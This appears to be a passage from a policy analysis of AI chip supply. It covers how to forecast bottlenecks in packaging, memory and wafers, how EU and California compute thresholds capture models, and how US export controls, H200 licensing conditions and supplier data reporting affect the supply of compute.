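A forecast should estimate each bottleneck separately. The 2024 study used one growth range for both packaging and memory, so it could not predict the bottleneck's shift from one to the other, which Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* describes in 2025. ICT Business' *AI Demand Drives Surge in Semiconductor Forecast for 2026* reports that the research firm Omdia expects memory, packaging and wafers all to stay scarce until at least 2027. When several inputs are scarce at once, a breakthrough in one adds little to chip output.

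Separate estimates are also a useful check on forecasts that start from demand. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video, includes a scenario in which the volume of AI video grows 60-fold from 2026 to 2030 and the number of chips grows with it. The model has no supply limits, but the paper notes that growth on that scale would need new packaging and memory factories, which have lead times of several years.

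Forecasters should also **separate growth that can continue from growth that can't**. A developer's compute grows by the product of four factors:

$$\text{growth} = \text{developer's share} \times \text{AI's share of wafers} \times \text{total wafers} \times \text{compute per wafer}.$$

The first two factors stop adding to growth when the shares stop rising. If total 3 nm output grows 25% a year and compute per wafer grows 44%, the rate Epoch AI assumed for compute per chip, the remaining growth is 1.8-fold a year. It could be lower, because chips become faster partly by using more silicon. A line fitted to recent data extends the combined growth from all four factors.

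Correlations between inputs also affect forecasts, in opposite directions for different parts of the supply chain. Epoch AI's 2024 model gave growth in power capacity and growth in chip production a correlation of 0.5, since investment drives both. Suppose a training run needs both inputs and each has a 50% chance of being sufficient. The chance that both are sufficient is 25% if they are independent, but about 34% with that correlation, so treating them as independent would make the forecast too pessimistic.

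Assuming that forecast errors are independent across suppliers of the same product understates the uncertainty in their total output. If the forecasts for five equal suppliers each have a typical error of 20%, the error in the total is 9% when the errors are independent and 15% when their correlation is 0.5. Most AI chip designers depend on TSMC and the same three memory makers, so the larger figure is more realistic.

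Forecast intervals should be asymmetric, and the direction of the asymmetry depends on the date. For the next year or two, existing factories limit how far supply can exceed the plan, but demand can fall without any such limit. If the stock of compute grows 2.5-fold in a year, that year's sales make up 60% of the year-end stock. Sales 10% above plan would make that stock 6% larger than planned, while sales at half the plan would make it 30% smaller.

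The upper end of the range should widen further ahead because suppliers have time to build more, as with ASML's faster expansion in 2026. The lower end has to allow for a long period of flat investment. If sales of AI compute grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and then follow the spending forecasts that Vanguard presents, with each dollar buying 30% more compute every year, the total sold by the end of 2030 would be about 440 million H100-equivalents. If that total instead keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, it would reach about 1.95 billion. A forecast for 2030 that includes only one of these paths is too narrow.

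Forecasts should give rare shocks their own probability. Suppose, for illustration, that a war or blockade had a 2% chance each year of stopping Taiwan's chip production. The chance over five years would be about 10%. Since a 90% interval leaves only 5% below its lower end, a risk of that size would have to lower the bottom of the range substantially, even though it would barely change the median.

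Finally, forecasters should **publish dated assumptions about each input**. In 2024, Epoch AI listed its growth rates for packaging and wafers, so anyone can now see that the packaging rate was about right and the wafer rate was wrong. A forecast that gives only total compute could be right only because its errors cancelled out.

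## Uneven chip supply and rules based on compute

Some rules for AI depend on how much compute exists and who has it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the standard argument for governing AI through compute: large data centers are hard to hide, owners can stop others from using their chips, regulators can count operations, and a few companies dominate key steps of production. Data and algorithms are much harder to control because people can copy them.

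The same work warns that training compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that better algorithms and hardware would force governments to keep changing their thresholds. Heim and Koessler (2024), whom Kumar and Manning (2025) cite in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, defend using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer scrutiny. Setting a threshold for that filter still requires an assumption about how fast training runs will grow.

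### Which models cross a threshold, and when

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. These rules became enforceable in August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, and places stricter duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

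The largest developers passed both lines some time ago. The run for Grok 4 was about 50 times the EU threshold and five times California's. A supply shock now matters mainly for developers further back. If a developer's largest run takes $C$ operations and grows by a factor of $G$ a year, it reaches a threshold $X$ after

$$t = \frac{\ln(X/C)}{\ln G} \text{ years}.$$

A developer whose training runs use 2×10²⁵ operations will reach California's compute threshold in one year if that amount grows fivefold a year, and in about a year and a half if it grows threefold.

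A chip shortage doesn't necessarily stop such a developer. A run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 3,900 H100s for 100 days, assuming each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations per second and runs at 30% utilization. Renting them costs about $19 million at $2 an hour per chip, roughly the 2024 price. A 30% rise in rents would add less than $6 million. A run at California's threshold costs ten times as much, so a shortage is more likely to delay it.

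Kumar and Manning forecast how many models will exceed each compute threshold. They assume that the compute used for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year, that 30 to 40% of it goes to training models for release, and that developers divide this share among models of different sizes as they did from 2017 to 2023. Their median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above 10²⁵ operations (90% interval: 103 to 306) and 81 above 10²⁶ (90% interval: 45 to 148).

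Shifting their median forecasts by six months gives a rough idea of what a delay or a surge in supply would do. The table shows the total number of models released by the end of 2027, interpolated between their year-end figures.

| Threshold, in operations | Supply six months late | On schedule | Supply six months early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 97 | 117 | 141 |
| 10²⁶ | 36 | 47 | 64 |
| 10²⁷ | 6 | 10 | 19 |

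A six-month surge adds about 20% to the number of models above the EU's threshold but nearly doubles the number above 10²⁷ FLOP. Fewer models have crossed the higher threshold, so each year's new models make up a larger share of the total. A government that raises its threshold to keep the number of models manageable therefore makes that number harder to predict.

These shifts are smaller than the forecast's uncertainty range of 76 to 201 models meeting the EU's compute threshold at the end of 2027. Kumar and Manning checked their model against 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell within its 90% intervals. This is a weak test because they built the model with data from the same years. Their counts also differ from the number of models the law covers. For example, they include models released only in China but leave out companies that modify someone else's model.

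### Updating a threshold by rule or by review

A fixed threshold covers more models each year, which could become a problem for the EU. Its unit for evaluating models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 is 77 models, or about two per employee. If the unit did not grow, there would be more than four models per employee by the end of 2028.

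The European Commission can change the threshold without a new law. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. In California, the Department of Technology has to recommend changes every year from 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

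Reviews of compute thresholds are slow compared with the growth of compute. If training runs grow fivefold a year, a two-year review leaves the threshold 25 times lower relative to the largest run. A threshold that rises automatically avoids this, but it builds a forecast of compute growth into the law. A long memory shortage could make that forecast too high. If the threshold rises fivefold a year while the largest run grows only threefold, after three years the threshold is 4.6 times too high relative to that run, and powerful models could escape the rules.

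Another option is to define the threshold relative to the largest run so far. Kumar and Manning expect a median of 14 to 16 new models a year within a factor of ten of the largest, with almost no change from 2025 to 2028. The reason for this stability lies in how developers have divided their compute. Let $T$ be the compute that goes into all released models in a year, and $M$ the part that goes into the largest. Historically, models of size $m$ or smaller have taken a share of roughly $m/M$ of the total. The number of models between $M/10$ and $M$ is then

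$$N = \frac{T}{M}\int_{M/10}^{M}\frac{dm}{m} = \frac{\ln 10}{s}, \qquad s = \frac{M}{T}.$$

If the largest model takes 16% of total compute, the middle of the range that Kumar and Manning use, $N$ is between 14 and 15. $N$ depends on total compute only through the largest model's share, $s$, so a delay that affects every developer equally doesn't change it. But if a shortage lets one developer outbid the rest and raises $s$ to 30%, $N$ falls to about eight.

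With Grok 4 as the largest known run, a relative threshold would now be about 5×10²⁵ operations, between the EU's threshold and California's. But a single huge run would raise it and exempt smaller models that are no safer than before. Regulators would also need to know the size of the largest run, which developers increasingly keep secret. Kumar and Manning note that the choice between a fixed and a relative threshold depends on whether the danger comes from a model's absolute compute or from its position relative to the frontier. A fixed threshold suits the first case better, and companies can plan around it. If a government wants a threshold that moves, tying it to measured training runs is safer than tying it to a forecast of chip supply.

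### How expected controls distort orders

Export controls can cause swings in chip orders, because a buyer who expects a ban has the same reason to over-order as one who expects rationing. Suppose Chinese companies need 100 chips a quarter and expect a ban in six months. They might buy 300 in each of the next two quarters and none in the following four. A forecaster who looks only at orders would think demand had tripled and then fallen to zero, even though the companies needed 100 chips a quarter throughout.

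The United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules several times afterwards. Sastry and colleagues cite reports that China was amassing chipmaking equipment and materials ahead of expected controls. ASML's accounts are consistent with this. China's share of its machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, as the Netherlands introduced export licensing for more advanced immersion DUV tools. ASML has never had permission to sell EUV tools to China. It attributed much of the increase to old Chinese orders, which it could fill because other customers had postponed theirs. Either a backlog or stockpiling can raise imports, and this increase probably reflects both.

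Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were also stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the first half of the year. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, issued the expected restrictions on HBM that December in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024).

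The Financial Times reported in August 2023 that four Chinese internet companies had ordered $5 billion worth of AI chips from Nvidia, including $4 billion for delivery in 2024. In October 2023 the United States banned sales to China of the chip model they had ordered. A forecast that counted those orders as 2024 sales to China would have been wrong because of the ban, even if it had predicted chip production and demand for AI correctly.

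A sudden rule can also leave the supplier with surplus chips. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the 2023 limits. In April 2025 it revealed that it would need a license to sell the chip to China, and in late July the government signaled that it might allow sales (Fortune, 2025). Between those dates, Nvidia recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments, about twice what it had lost by misjudging demand in the whole 2022 fiscal cycle. It had committed to wafers, packaging and memory months before it knew the rules.

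Forecasters can account for early buying by noting the date of each announced or rumored rule next to the sales data. They should treat a jump in Chinese orders just before such a date mostly as purchases that would otherwise have come in later quarters.

### The condition that exports not reduce US supply

In January 2026 the United States began to consider exports of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case, under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule sets a performance limit of 21,000, measured as a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The H200 scores about 1,979 × 8, or 15,800, which is below the limit. A Blackwell chip is roughly 2.5 times as fast and far exceeds it.

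The exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay any existing or new US order for its advanced chips, "taking into account normal lead times". It must also certify that these sales won't divert foundry capacity from similar or better chips for US users. Total shipments of the product to China and Macau can't exceed 50% of what US customers have received. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) explains that companies can measure this cap in units or in total performance. Under the cap, China can get at most a third of the combined shipments to the two countries.

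The cap is easy to check, because applicants must state how many units they have shipped in the United States. The other two conditions require a comparison with what would have happened without the exports. "Normal lead times" is also a vague standard for a product whose delivery times have ranged from about 8 to 52 weeks, since almost no export would count as causing a delay if a year's wait were considered normal.

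The condition may have been impossible to meet if read strictly. In August 2026, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia's "unconstrained growth would be a lot higher" (The Next Web, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, 2026), so some customers were already waiting. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA’s H200 chips to China* doubts that companies can credibly give the assurance while fabs run at full capacity. The bureau seems to expect little analysis from companies, since it estimated that the new policy would bring 100 more applications a year and only 28.3 more hours of paperwork, or about 17 minutes per application.

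Outsiders can estimate part of the answer. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* lists this condition among the uses of its data, which convert chip sales into wafers, packaging and memory. To take a rough example, suppose Nvidia makes 600,000 H200s for China, 30 packages fit on a CoWoS wafer, and 95% of them work. The chips then take

$$\frac{600{,}000}{30 \times 0.95} \approx 21{,}000 \text{ wafers},$$

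or about nine days of TSMC's packaging capacity at the end of 2025. At six stacks per chip, they also take 3.6 million stacks of HBM. If 16 Blackwell packages fit on a wafer, the same packaging capacity could have produced about 320,000 Blackwell chips, equal to 800,000 H100s.

That comparison gives an upper limit on US customers' loss of packaging, because Hopper and Blackwell chips use different versions of CoWoS. CNAS reported that Nvidia moved TSMC capacity from the H200 to Rubin when Chinese sales stalled, which suggests that at least some capacity was interchangeable. A full test would compare US customers' waiting times and TSMC's production plans before and after each license. It should also cover memory, which the condition on diverted capacity doesn't mention.

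Nvidia needed no new production capacity to supply the H200s it already had in stock when the rule took effect. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objects that any deal to sell more chips to China "means fewer Nvidia chips for U.S. firms", according to TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled*. For chips already made, that is true only if American companies would otherwise have bought them. Rising H100 rental prices in 2026 suggest that many would have.

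In practice, Beijing has limited the trade more than Washington has. The United States approved about ten Chinese buyers, each allowed up to 75,000 chips according to The Standard, or about 750,000 in total. By November 2026, ByteDance and Tencent had received about 10,000 each, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*. About 600,000 more were in Hong Kong while China withheld approval for large imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

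Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended in October, about 2% of its data-center revenue. It then stopped shipping them and gave no reason, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, that is about 96,000 chips, so most of the chips stored in Hong Kong were probably not part of that quarter's sales. The stored chips equal about 3% of AI compute sold by the end of 2025. A forecaster who counts production will include them in the world's compute, although nobody is using them.

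### A few suppliers as control points

A government that wants to limit AI compute has few companies to deal with, chiefly TSMC, ASML and the three memory makers. Ownership of the finished chips is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that the five largest cloud companies held 63% of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025.

Concentrated chip supply makes limits enforceable as long as buyers have no alternative, but limits also give buyers a reason to develop one. Sastry and colleagues describe the concern that export controls have sped up China's efforts to make its own chips, citing the 7 nm processor in a 2023 Huawei phone. Others reply that China was pursuing independence long before 2022. Both can be true, because controls can bring more money and customers to a program that already existed. Beijing's reluctance to allow H200 imports fits this pattern,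 since they would take sales from Chinese chipmakers.

Controls on chips also risk retaliation. China has restricted exports of raw materials that chipmakers need, so a control could end up reducing the supply of chips everywhere. A company that makes a good control point, such as TSMC, is also a single point of failure, and a stoppage there would interrupt supply to companies that obey the rules as well as to those that don't. Building TSMC fabs in Arizona reduces the danger from an earthquake or a war without adding another supplier to monitor. A stronger Samsung or Intel would protect supply better, but governments would have to coordinate more companies.

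Controls early in the supply chain are the hardest to evade but the slowest to take effect. Each EUV tool takes many planes to ship and ASML staff to install, so a chipmaker can hardly smuggle one. But tools already in fabs keep producing chips after deliveries stop. The table is based on a scenario in which governments stop all new deliveries at the end of 2026. It starts from 275 tools at the end of 2025 and uses ASML's plan, including the 110 tools under study for 2028.

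| End of year | Tools on ASML's plan | Tools if deliveries stop | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 340 | 340 | 0 |
| 2027 | 425 | 340 | −20% |
| 2028 | 535 | 340 | −36% |

Two years after the ban, chipmakers have as many tools as on the day it began. AI output could keep growing, because AI companies could take capacity from other products and designers could get more computing from each wafer. If AI's share of EUV capacity rose from 25% to 60% over three years and compute per wafer grew 1.4-fold a year, yearly production of AI compute would still grow by a factor of

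$$\frac{60}{25} \times 1.4^3 \approx 6.6.$$

Growth at 2.5-fold a year would multiply AI compute by about 16, so the ban would slow its growth substantially but not stop it. Chipmakers would weaken the ban further by ordering as many tools as they could as soon as they expected it. Cutting off maintenance and spare parts would take effect faster because the machines need regular service, but it would also reduce the supply of chips for phones, cars and hospitals.

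Limits on finished chips work sooner than limits on lithography tools. A halt in chip sales would leave total compute noticeably below its trend within months. Rules for cloud companies can take effect within days, because they apply to chips already running. A limit on lithography tools would therefore give little help to a government that may need to slow AI development at short notice, and is better suited to holding down compute in the 2030s.

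### What suppliers could report

Most of the figures that regulators would need exist only inside companies.

| Data | Who has it now | What it would help to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers by process and packaging by type | TSMC; analysts estimate both | Did exports use capacity that US customers needed? |
| Memory stacks by buyer | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | Is memory limiting AI chip output? |
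| Original requests, planned capacity and deliveries | Chip designers and their suppliers | Did buyers over-order, or did suppliers build too little? |
| Chips installed and running | Cloud companies; Epoch AI estimates totals | How much of the compute sold is in use? |
| Operations in each training run | Developers; the EU, for models above its line | Which models cross a threshold? |

Governments already collect some data on chip supply. Applicants for H200 licenses must report their domestic shipments, supply data, and a list of certain remote users to the United States. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) requires foundries and packaging companies to vet the designers of advanced chips and report on some newer customers. Both rules are meant to keep chips from reaching the wrong buyers,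 so neither produces regular data on capacity and orders.

An earlier US rule, Executive Order 14110 of 2023, went further. It required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the location and size of any computing cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, as Sastry and colleagues describe. About 50,000 H100s running at peak 8-bit speed would reach the cluster threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

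Suppliers object mainly to disclosing customers' confidential information. When the Commerce Department ran its voluntary survey in 2021, TSMC promised not to share such information, and South Korean memory makers left it out of their answers. An order book can reveal a designer's next product, and disclosing a supplier's inventory can weaken its position in price negotiations. Sastry and colleagues add that such a government database would be a prime target for espionage.

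Regulators could reduce these risks by publishing only totals, by waiting a few quarters to publish, or by using the kind of encryption that Ulrich and colleagues propose for the wider chip industry. Totals are harder to make anonymous when one company makes most of a product. Total CoWoS capacity, for example, is very nearly TSMC's own.

How governments use the data will also affect its accuracy. If officials divide scarce chips according to reported needs, buyers will exaggerate those needs, just as they do with suppliers. If a license depends on showing that supply is ample, the exporter has reason to understate how long its customers wait. Officials could check both kinds of report against deliveries and electricity use, which are harder to falsify than stated demand.
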